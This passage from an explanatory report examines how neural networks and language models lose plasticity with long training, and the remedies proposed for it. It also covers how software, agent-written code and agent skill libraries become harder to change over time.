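These networks were small by modern standards, and none of them handled language. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, whose Vietnamese test of plasticity was described earlier, tested whether language models have the same problem and whether size protects them. They trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), not counting the table that turns word fragments into numbers. The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, for up to 48 cycles, or nearly 2 trillion tokens.

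At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, because practice with other languages helped. The 53-million-parameter model improved its score by 0.5%, and the largest by more than 1.5%. Then every model reached a point after which more training made Vietnamese harder to learn. The researchers call this the onset of plasticity loss, and it generally came later in larger models:

| Parameters | Onset (in 5-billion-token tasks) | Onset (in tokens) | Fitted law's estimate (tasks) |
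|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

The slowdowns from plasticity loss are small, and differences between the initial training languages often hid them. In the 5-million-parameter model, training first in Russian rather than English made the Vietnamese score 1.7% worse. The team therefore estimated the onset of plasticity loss only from tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which affect Vietnamese by similar amounts, and averaged neighbouring results.

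A model past its onset is still learning, though its score has started to fall from its best. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after about 80 billion tokens, but it took about 320 billion for its score to fall back to its level after the first cycle.

### A scaling law, and how far to trust it

The last column of the table comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to the eight results:

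*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

*T* is the number of tasks before onset and *P* is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, *P*^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, and multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 5 times as long to reach onset (7^0.8269 ≈ 5), or about 9 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size multiplies the time to onset by about 1.8 (2^0.8269).

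Because the exponent is below 1, a larger model can train on more text before it starts to lose plasticity, but less text per parameter. Under the law, the loss begins at about 1,800 tokens per parameter for a model with one billion parameters and about 1,300 for one with seven billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making models bigger will delay this loss but not prevent it.

Whether real models get that far depends on how long developers train them. A well-known rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, far below either figure. But many developers train for much longer, because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The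 law would put the onset for a model of that size at about 10 trillion tokens.

That prediction stretches the law a long way, since the largest model in the experiment was about 25 times smaller than Llama-3-8B. The exponent is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.10, so an exponent of 1, under which doubling the size would double the delay, is less than two standard errors away. The researchers tried other formulas too, and these fit less well, but extending them to larger models gives very different answers:

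| Formula | Typical error when predicting a left-out model | Onset at 1 billion parameters | Onset at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (the one above) | 18 tasks | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens |
| Straight line | 31 tasks | 1.9 trillion tokens | 12.6 trillion tokens |
| Logarithmic | 25 tasks | 0.6 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion tokens |

The law also doesn't predict how severe the loss becomes after its onset. Learning could slow by 2% or by half.

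### Does the change have to be sudden?

Most experiments on plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) suspected that this exaggerates the loss of plasticity, because the real world usually changes more slowly. For example, the word "sick" gained the meaning "cool" while people kept using it to mean "ill".

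Researchers made the transitions between tasks gradual in four artificial benchmarks. In one version, the training data came entirely from the old task at first, and the share from the new task rose step by step. In another, each picture faded into its counterpart from the next task. Networks kept their ability to learn for much longer than when tasks changed abruptly.

Liu and Mou explain this by picturing the loss as a landscape in which training moves the network downhill. A sudden change of task replaces the landscape, and the network may end up near a poor valley it can't leave. If the landscape shifts only slightly, the network can follow its old valley to the new position. They prove that this works when the valley is bowl-shaped near the bottom and each shift is small enough. A real language model's landscape may not meet those conditions.

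Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found evidence that gradual change isn't a complete solution. They trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and Vietnamese still eventually became harder for all three to learn. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first score, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The comparison is rough, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other.

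These results are compatible. Sudden changes seem to make plasticity loss worse, but a network can also lose plasticity without them, at least if it is very small and trains for a very long time.

### Overtrained models

Ordinary language models first go through a long phase of training on general text, called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of examples, often to make them follow instructions. Springer and colleagues asked whether too much pretraining makes fine-tuning less effective.

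The researchers used OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy did about as well as one with half the pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in seven-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

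To find out why it happens, they trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The noise did more damage to the models that had trained for longer. Springer and colleagues also proved that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength *σ* removes an error of *σ*². But it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds an error of 2*dγ*²*σ*, where *d* is the width of the network and *γ* the size of the noise. The net change in error is

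(2*dγ*² − *σ*) × *σ*

Suppose 2*dγ*² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 then lowers the error by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06, so the error would be lower if training stopped before the network learned the weaker pattern. With more noise, the best stopping point comes earlier.

Overtraining overlaps with loss of plasticity, but much of the damage is forgetting. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the same amount of change makes an overtrained model lose more of its old abilities. A smaller learning rate protects those abilities but can leave the model unable to learn the new task properly. In some of the small-model experiments, more pretraining also worsened performance on the new task, even with the best learning rate, which is closer to what Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured.

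Those researchers point out that their law fits the overtraining results. For a model with one billion parameters, the law predicts trouble at 1.8 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues found it beyond about 2.5 trillion. For a model with seven billion, the law predicts no trouble before 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues found none up to 3 trillion. This is weak support, since any formula that put the larger model's onset above 3 trillion would fit that result too. The result does count against the logarithmic formula in the table, which would put that onset at 0.9 trillion.

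### Narrowing memory

A third line of evidence suggests that learning slows down during ordinary pretraining, and in larger models too. Each layer of a language model contains a block that works somewhat like a memory. It holds thousands of stored vectors (lists of numbers) and combines them in different proportions depending on the text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how evenly a model uses these vectors. If vector *i* gets a share *pᵢ* of the total use in a layer, the layer's knowledge entropy is

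−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

With four vectors used equally, this is 1.39. If one vector gets 97% of the use and the other three get 1% each, it is 0.17. The figure for the whole model is the sum over its layers.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining in OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The researchers took copies from different stages of pretraining and trained them further on medical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. Copies from late in pretraining learned fewer of the invented facts and forgot more of their earlier knowledge. Copies from about halfway through performed best overall, because the earliest copies learned readily but had weaker general language ability.

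Across the copies, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with how much the model learned. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because both fall as training goes on, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. Changing the entropy directly is a better test. When the researchers boosted the least-used half of the vectors in the final model, it learned more and forgot less. It still did worse than an earlier copy that had similar entropy naturally, so narrow use of memory can be only part of the explanation.

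The results for the seven-billion-parameter model are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the scaling law. OLMo's training text contains about 3 trillion tokens, but the law predicts that the decline in a model of that size begins only at 9 trillion. The two experiments measure different things, though: one tests how well a model absorbs a few facts that it sees ten times each, and the other tests how quickly it learns a language from 5 billion tokens. A model might well get worse at the first while still improving at the second.

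### What goes wrong inside the network

Researchers have proposed several causes, each with a plausible mechanism. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked some of the main ones as their models trained. They reported results in most detail for the models with 12, 53 and 106 million parameters.

Dormant units are one possible cause. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the slope for its incoming weights is zero and the unit stays inactive. The language models used a smoother type of unit that rarely becomes completely inactive, so the team counted a unit as dormant if its activity was at most 1% of its layer's average. By this measure, over 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model,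 which lost the most plasticity of the three, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse.

Weights also tend to grow during training, which makes each update matter less. Adding 0.01 changes a weight of 0.5 by 2%, but a weight of 5 by only 0.2%. Modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so the relative change is often what matters. But weight growth again did not coincide with the decline in learning. The average weight in the 106-million-parameter model shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, just as its ability to learn Vietnamese was declining. In the 53-million-parameter model, weights grew for the first seven cycles while learning improved.

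Language models also have attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it. A head contributes little if it becomes "lazy", spreading its attention almost evenly, or "collapsed", fixing on one or two positions. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads appeared before the onset in the largest of the three models and after it in the smallest. Collapse can reverse without any help, as it did in one entire layer of the 53-million-parameter model after several cycles.

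Other researchers blame a loss of variety among the network's units. Units that started out different may come to respond to the same things, so that a layer with 1,000 units carries only 50 independent signals. This number is roughly the layer's rank. Dohare and colleagues found that rank fell sharply in the robot ant's network and that most units became dormant. A related idea is that the curvature of the loss landscape changes as training continues. The landscape may become flat in most directions, which leaves the network few ways to improve, or very steep in some, which makes training unstable.

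Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. For example, a network with 100 possible inputs might have hidden units that respond to 98 of them, each in a distinct way, and give zero for the other two. Its rank is then 98 out of a possible 100. Suppose the next task is to output 1 for the first of those two inputs, −1 for the second and 0 for everything else. If the network currently outputs zero for everything, it is already right about the 98 inputs and can learn nothing from them. No hidden unit is active for the other two, so every slope is zero and the network will never improve. On the same task, a large enough network with random weights would very probably remove almost all of the error in a single step.

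Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, based on how strong and consistent the slopes are on the new task. In two standard tests, it was more reliable than measures that ignore the task's correct answers at predicting which copies of a network would learn best.

A self-improving AI can't rely on the number of dormant units or the size of its weights to confirm that it can still learn, because these measures can look good while a network is losing plasticity, or look bad while it is improving. At present, the dependable check is to train a copy on something new and see whether it learns.

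### Shrinking weights

Since large weights are one suspect, the simplest remedies make them smaller. Ash and Adams proposed a method called shrink and perturb, which changes every weight before new training begins:

new weight = *λ* × old weight + small random noise

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. Shrinking makes a network less confident while mostly keeping its answers. Suppose its final scores are 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", which translates into an 88% probability of "cat". If the scores shrink to 2 and 1, "cat" still wins, but with 73%. In a warm-started network, unfamiliar examples produce much steeper slopes than familiar ones, so they dominate the updates. Shrinking brings the two closer together. The price is training time, because a network that shrinks more has more to relearn. Regularly applying this method reduced plasticity loss in the experiments by Dohare and colleagues, but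 in the 100-category test it didn't eliminate it.

Weight decay does something similar at every training step by pulling each weight slightly towards zero. Language model developers usually set it to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that gets no other updates keeps about 90% of its size after 1,000 steps. If weight decay is set to 1.0, it keeps about 37%.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with more decay than the usual 0.1 learned the new tasks better. On the reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. Very high settings, such as 10, can badly damage pretraining.

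One of their comparisons shows how a self-improving system could go wrong. With the longest training, a decay of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609 and a decay of 0.3 gave a slightly worse 2.621, but after fine-tuning, the model trained with 0.3 was noticeably better. An AI that tuned its own training by picking whichever version scored best after pretraining would have chosen 0.1 and ended up with the less adaptable model. It could avoid this by judging each version after further training, but every comparison would then take more compute.

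Small weights also have drawbacks. In the ant experiment, a penalty on large weights prevented the collapse, but the weights became so small that the robot couldn't stick to a good way of walking. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models trained for a very long time, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh the gain in plasticity.

### Replacing parts

Other remedies put fresh randomness into the network. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but also resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values at each step. The network therefore always has some units that behave as if training had just begun, and it loses little knowledge because the units it resets were doing little. This method did best on the long series of ImageNet tasks and eliminated plasticity loss in the 100-category test.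 With the ant, it also needed a mild penalty on large weights, because without one the results depended heavily on the exact settings. The popular techniques Adam, normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) all made plasticity loss worse in these experiments.

A newer method, FIRE, adjusts all the weights at once. The weights of a layer form a matrix, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. After long training, it may stretch some directions a lot and almost flatten others, so that signals along the flattened directions hardly get through. FIRE looks for the matrix closest to the current one that stretches every direction equally. It does this by first scaling the matrix down and then repeatedly replacing each stretch *s* with

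1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³

A stretch of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Stretches near zero take longer to recover, growing by about half each time.

*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that five repetitions were enough for good results and that the procedure added less than 1% to training time. FIRE matched or beat shrink and perturb in almost all of the tests, which covered image recognition, video games, simulated humanoid robots and a language model with 0.1 billion parameters. Resetting the language model completely did worse than leaving it alone, because the reset erased too much useful knowledge. Continual backpropagation also did poorly in the image tests, despite its success in earlier work, probably because these tests measured how well learning carries over to new pictures, and reviving silent units mainly helps a network fit its training data. FIRE has so far been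 tested only where the network can keep training on its old data, which protects it from forgetting.

All of these methods have to balance new learning against old knowledge. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, compared the two in the internal layers of ten language models. The better a training method preserved old tasks there, the less the model tended to gain from new ones, with an average correlation of −0.74. They also found that much of the apparent damage is in the final layer, which turns the model's internal signals into answers. When they retrained only that layer, models trained with the better methods against forgetting closed 96–99% of the gap between them and a model trained on everything at once. For plain training on one task after another, the figure was about three-quarters. Retraining one layer takes little compute, so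 it makes sense to try that before resetting anything deeper.

### Evidence at large scale

No study has yet shown that any of these remedies preserves plasticity in a large language model over a long series of tasks. The tests of weight decay come closest in size, at 4 billion parameters, but each model was fine-tuned only once. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard decay of 0.1 throughout, so nobody knows whether a higher setting would have delayed the loss of plasticity in their models or prevented it. They mention a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues that aims to maintain plasticity in models with more than a billion parameters, but it was tested on only eight tasks, which may be too few for the loss to appear.

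Cost is a large part of the reason. Dohare and colleagues estimate that a systematic study of plasticity takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as training a single network, because it needs long runs, many settings and many repetitions. For a language model whose training costs millions of dollars, such a study would cost billions.

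## Do specialised skills and subsystems make a system harder to change?

A system can become harder to change even if its neural network remains just as able to learn. An AI agent also keeps code, memories and instructions outside its weights, and newer pieces usually rely on older ones. A better way of working then has to outperform the current one combined with everything the agent has built around it.

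### Why old skills win

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this problem the Investment Principle in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He wrote that "our oldest ideas have unfair advantages over those that come later". The earlier people learn a skill, the more methods they build on it, and a new idea has to compete with all of those methods. Minsky's example is a pianist who takes up the organ. Piano technique works well enough on an organ that it is easiest to keep using it and fix each flaw as it appears. Learning organ technique from the beginning would probably give better results in the end, but the pianist would play worse at first.

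This can block a change forever. Suppose a system earns 10 points per task with its old method. A new method earns 4 points the first time and one more with each use, up to 16.

| Task | Old method | New method | Total gain from having switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | −21 |
| 13 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | +522 |

After 13 tasks, the new method's total score catches up with the old one's, and it pulls well ahead after that. But a system that always picks the method with the higher score on the next task will never try the new one, because its first use would score 4 and the old method scores 10. If someone forces the system to use the new method three times, it will then go back to the old one, because the fourth use would score only 7. The bandit agent described earlier got stuck because it misjudged an arm it had stopped trying, but this system could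 know every number in the table and still not switch.

Switching methods gets harder the longer a system waits. Suppose that after every ten tasks the system writes a shortcut that works only with the old method and adds a point to its score on each later task. After 40 tasks, the old method earns 14 points a task, and switching would take 39 tasks to break even, even if the system wrote no more shortcuts. A system that plans 14 tasks ahead would have switched at the start but would not switch after 40 tasks.

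A self-improving AI that keeps a change only when its test score goes up follows the same short-sighted rule. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* avoids this by keeping an archive of its versions and building on many of them, including some that score worse than their parents. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a standard test made of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The score dipped twice along the line of ancestors leading to the best agent. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at the first dip, though the system might have found another route.

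Another system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates agents partly by how well their descendants perform, because an agent's current score doesn't always predict further improvement (*Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026).

### Chess masters who miss the shorter win

Psychologists have shown that a familiar method can hide a better one, even from experts. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave 34 strong chess players a position with two winning sequences. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move pattern, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second position.

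| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0% |

Candidate masters did no better when a familiar winning solution was on the board than average players did when it was absent. Across the skill levels, the familiar solution lowered players' performance by about three standard deviations of chess strength. A player that much weaker than their opponent would almost never win a game. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

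*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* describes an experiment by the same researchers in which the players didn't notice the effect. Candidate masters said they were searching for a shorter win, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. Twelve other experts, after seeing both solutions, guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the short one, but none had. Asking a system whether its habits keep it from finding something better may therefore be a poor way to find out.

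The effect has limits that matter for the comparison with AI. The strongest players were the least affected, so more expertise brought more flexibility within this group. The others could still find the short win, since they all found it once the familiar one was gone, but they took about twice as long as similar players who had never seen the first position (78 seconds against 37). Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it. The effect requires an old method that works reasonably well, like the one that earns 10 points per task.

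The groups were also small, with 6 to 11 strong players at each level, and the mechanism involves human attention, so it may not apply to an AI. But a developer could easily run a similar experiment on an AI agent by hiding one of its stored skills from a copy and giving the copy the same task.

### Does software grow old?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the problem is much more general. In 2012 he proposed that systems which adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another, and he gave brains, product designs, species and software as examples. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire replied in 2015 with a blog post, *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* Lemire thought Hanson was wrong, but wrote that if Hanson was right, an AI meant to last a long time might have to limit how much it learned.

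His main counterexamples were programs that have become more useful with age. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, to run Unix on 386 PCs. The kernel now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android. The Apache web server's name is a play on "a patched server", because programmers have patched it so often.

Lemire accepted that a change is more likely to cause trouble in a more complex program, but he thought programmers had learned to cope. One way is modularity, which means dividing a program into parts that can work and change separately. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, so programmers can check perhaps a few thousand lines of code and ignore the millions of others. Abstraction lets them write a program that plays songs without knowing how the sound chip works. Automated tests and version control also help them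 improve software with each update. Lemire attributed people's loss of flexibility to physical damage to the brain and to the weaker incentive to learn new skills when old ones already earn a living. An AI wouldn't suffer that damage, and he expected older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

He conceded one form of decay, called technical debt. It builds up when programmers in a hurry make quick fixes without proper design or testing, much as a student can learn just enough to pass an exam. But he thought it was as likely to affect young software as old, and that using a program in many different settings tends to expose the debt and remove it.

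Hanson answered almost a year later in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He divided a system into content, which people can add or change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. As a system accumulates content that fits its architecture, the architecture gets harder to change. Linux and Apache could grow old and large, Hanson argued, because their core architecture still suited a stable problem. Companies were replacing Oracle's database because its architecture didn't suit the new conditions. Lemire had noted that Oracle wasn't designed to run on thousands of cloud servers. Lemire had also suggested that programmers start from scratch partly because writing code is more fun than reading it. Hanson replied that they do so far too often for that to be the only reason.

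Lemire had complained that Hanson offered no mechanism. Hanson gives one in *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. To handle something new, he says, programmers usually have to make matching changes in several parts of a program. Those parts then depend on each other, so a change to one forces a change to the others. He admits he can't fully explain why this happens, but says it is clear to anyone who has written a lot of software.

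Simple arithmetic shows why such dependencies could do little harm for years and then a great deal. Suppose each edit forces *m* further edits elsewhere, on average. The total number of edits for one change is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, a change takes 2 edits. At 0.8 it takes 5, and at 0.95 it takes 20. When *m* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a single change can spread through most of the program. Programmers can lower *m* by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Hanson agrees that this helps, but thinks it becomes less effective with repetition and only delays the rot. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he was still explaining why large programs inevitably rot.

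Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows generalist species as one clear exception. They seem to have kept their ability to adapt over aeons, perhaps because they evolved ways to prevent rot despite large drawbacks. He adds that people who imagine a superintelligence improving itself forever haven't given rot enough thought.

### What would settle the argument

Lemire proposed a test: if Hanson is right, it should be possible to measure a program's "age", and a heavily modified program such as Linux should age faster than one that people rarely change. Lemire expected the opposite. But popular programs get both more changes and more care, so this comparison can't show the effect of the changes alone. Many of the changes may also be what Hanson calls content, which he agrees is easy to add.

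A better test would make the same architectural change to several programs that have the same architecture but different amounts of content, and record how much work each change takes. Hanson's view implies that the work will increase steeply with content, even in well-maintained programs, whereas it should increase much less if Lemire is right about modularity and testing. The testers would have to decide beforehand which parts count as architecture, because otherwise Hanson could explain any long-lived program by saying that its architecture never needed to change.

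The research on software evolution includes no study of this kind, but it does weaken the strongest version of Hanson's claim. From the 1970s onward, the computer scientist Manny Lehman proposed a set of "laws" based on his experience of industrial software. According to *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016), one of them is that a program's complexity increases as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Both sides of the debate could accept the law with that condition. They disagree about how much effort the work takes and whether it can succeed indefinitely.

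The same review describes a redesign of the Mozilla web browser that reduced coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on each other. Coupling stayed low as the browser kept growing. This is probably the best evidence for Lemire, because programmers changed a large program's architecture and the benefit lasted. Hanson could reply that a redesign on that scale takes a lot of work.

Linux doesn't clearly support either side. According to *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024), researchers have seen it as a prime example in support of Lehman's laws, but its developers also refactor it continuously and heavily. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson examined 810 versions released over 14 years. The average complexity of its functions (the small named units that make up a program) fell over time, but mainly because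 developers added so many simple ones. If a program has ten functions with a complexity of 20 and gains ninety with a complexity of 2, the average drops from 20 to 3.8, even though the original ten are as complex as before.

### When AI agents extend their own code

Human programmers choose when to stop and clean up their code. To test how AI agents handle this, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its existing code without seeing the tests. In one problem, the agent had to build a tool for searching Python files, then extend it to other languages, and then add searches based on the structure of the code.

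The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions, which they call structural erosion. They first gave each function a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to 30 paths and 144 lines, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

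Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in about as many. The average number of overgrown functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model copied the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a shared helper.

Stages also cost 2.2 times as much on average at the end as at the beginning, although the agents were by then changing a much smaller fraction of their programs. The share of stages at which a program passed all the tests of its core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No agent completed any problem with every test passing at every stage.

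This fits Hanson's account, but later stages may simply have been harder, and bigger programs take longer to read. Orlanski and colleagues always had agents extend their own code. Having a second agent add the same new requirement to a well-structured program with the same features would show how much of the extra cost came from bad structure.

Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' programs and 0.34 for 473 human-written ones. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, and it rose about five times more slowly per step than in the agents' programs. However, a step in a mature project may be a much smaller job than adding a whole feature.

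Agents told to avoid common kinds of bad code started with better code. With GPT 5.5, average erosion was 58% lower. In most cases, though, the code still got worse at about the same rate, and the agents passed slightly fewer tests. GPT 5.4's code instead improved from start to finish with these instructions, so agents may be able to avoid the decline, at least on projects of this length. Under ordinary instructions, GPT 5.5 solved the most stages and had the lowest erosion of any model, which suggests that more capable models might do better. But Opus 4.7's code was slightly more eroded than the older Opus 4.5's, and all of these models are behind the best of late 2026.

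*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a second benchmark, found a similar result on larger projects. Agents that scored above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% on a series of changes that built on each other. Part of this drop comes from earlier bugs that break later work, which can happen even if the agent's code is easy to change.

Most benchmarks reward an agent only for getting the present task right, so training on them doesn't reward it for keeping its code flexible. *SWE-CI* (2026) proposes a score based on whether the code still works after future modifications. Like planning 14 tasks ahead, this score weighs early decisions by how much they help or hinder later ones.

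### Skills and memories

Agents also accumulate written skills, which are short documents that each explain how to do a certain kind of task. An agent loads a skill when it needs it. Experts write many of these documents, and agents increasingly revise them.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert skills and improve them, thirty times in a row, without testing the results. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills. On a set of 87 practical tasks, their average pass rate had fallen by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. On medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no skill.

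To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models had mostly kept what they would have written anyway and lost what the expert had added, much as the pianist in Minsky's example keeps playing the organ like a piano.

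On the practical tasks, restoring the lost points that the model wouldn't have written itself recovered most of the lost performance. Marking those points in the original skill and asking the agent to follow them raised the pass rate 4.8 percentage points above the unmarked original's. An agent that keeps the original and tests each rewrite should be able to avoid much of this loss, as long as its tests cover the situations the expert had in mind.

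A growing collection of skills causes a different problem, because the agent has to find the right one. In a controlled test reported in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), an agent chose the right skill 96–98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32, 78% from 128, and 64% from 256. These results are less encouraging than Lemire's response to a similar worry about memory, which was that Google's search engine doesn't slow to a crawl as the web grows. *Skill-Use* (2026) found a drop when a library grew from one skill to ten and little change from ten to thirty, but it didn't test libraries of more than thirty. Most of the failures in its larger libraries came from agents that used no skill at all.

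Better organisation helps a lot, which supports Lemire's wider point. Arranging skills in a hierarchy delays the decline. *SkillOps* (2026) describes a system that removes broken skills and checks that each skill produces the kind of output the next one needs. In a test where up to 90% of the skill library was degraded, the system succeeded on 80.5% of tasks with a library of 2,000 skills, more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next best method.

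How an agent manages its skills also matters. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and reused its skills often, while the much older GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills that it rarely reused. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that wrong skills learned early could keep harming later performance, and that small libraries of well-revised skills worked best.

Revising old skills is still difficult. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a test in which software updates had made some of an agent's skills outdated. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating them. The review also describes a robot system that checks each skill only once, when it enters the library, so the check would miss a skill that later stopped working.

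### When modules help and when they get in the way

Modularity helps a system keep learning when a new fact about the world affects only one module. An agent can then replace a faulty skill without disturbing the others, test the replacement separately, and restore the old version if the new one is worse. This is harder inside a neural network, where the same weights serve many purposes.

The protection depends on the interface, which is the agreement about what modules pass to each other. The code-search tool might have a separate module for each programming language, each passing lines of text to a central search module. Adding Go or Rust would then take one new module and no other changes. But a search for "every function call with two arguments" needs the grammatical structure of the code, which plain lines of text don't show, so the search module and every language module would have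 to change. That would take far more work with thirty languages than with three. In Hanson's terms, each new language is content that makes the architecture harder to change.

A fixed interface can also stop a module from learning things its learning method could easily handle. For example, the hospital AI's laboratory module might report each kidney test only as "normal" or "abnormal". If the new disease first shows up as a small rise within the normal range, the diagnosis module will never detect that rise, however many patients it studies. Retraining the diagnosis module won't help until somebody changes what the laboratory module reports.

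Minsky's most extreme example of such an interface is the genetic code. He thought it was not especially efficient or reliable, but it has hardly changed in a billion years because changing one detail would disrupt so many proteins that no cell could survive. Yet evolution has produced everything from bacteria to whales with that code. So an interface that is impossible to change can still leave enormous room for learning, as long as it can express what the new designs need.

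Engineers can change an interface without changing everything at once, which evolution mostly can't do. They add a second interface next to the old one, write a converter between the two, and move the modules over one at a time. The system keeps working throughout, so it avoids the early losses that block the switch in Minsky's principle. But it has to maintain two interfaces for a while, so a system that judges itself on short-term efficiency may never add the second one.

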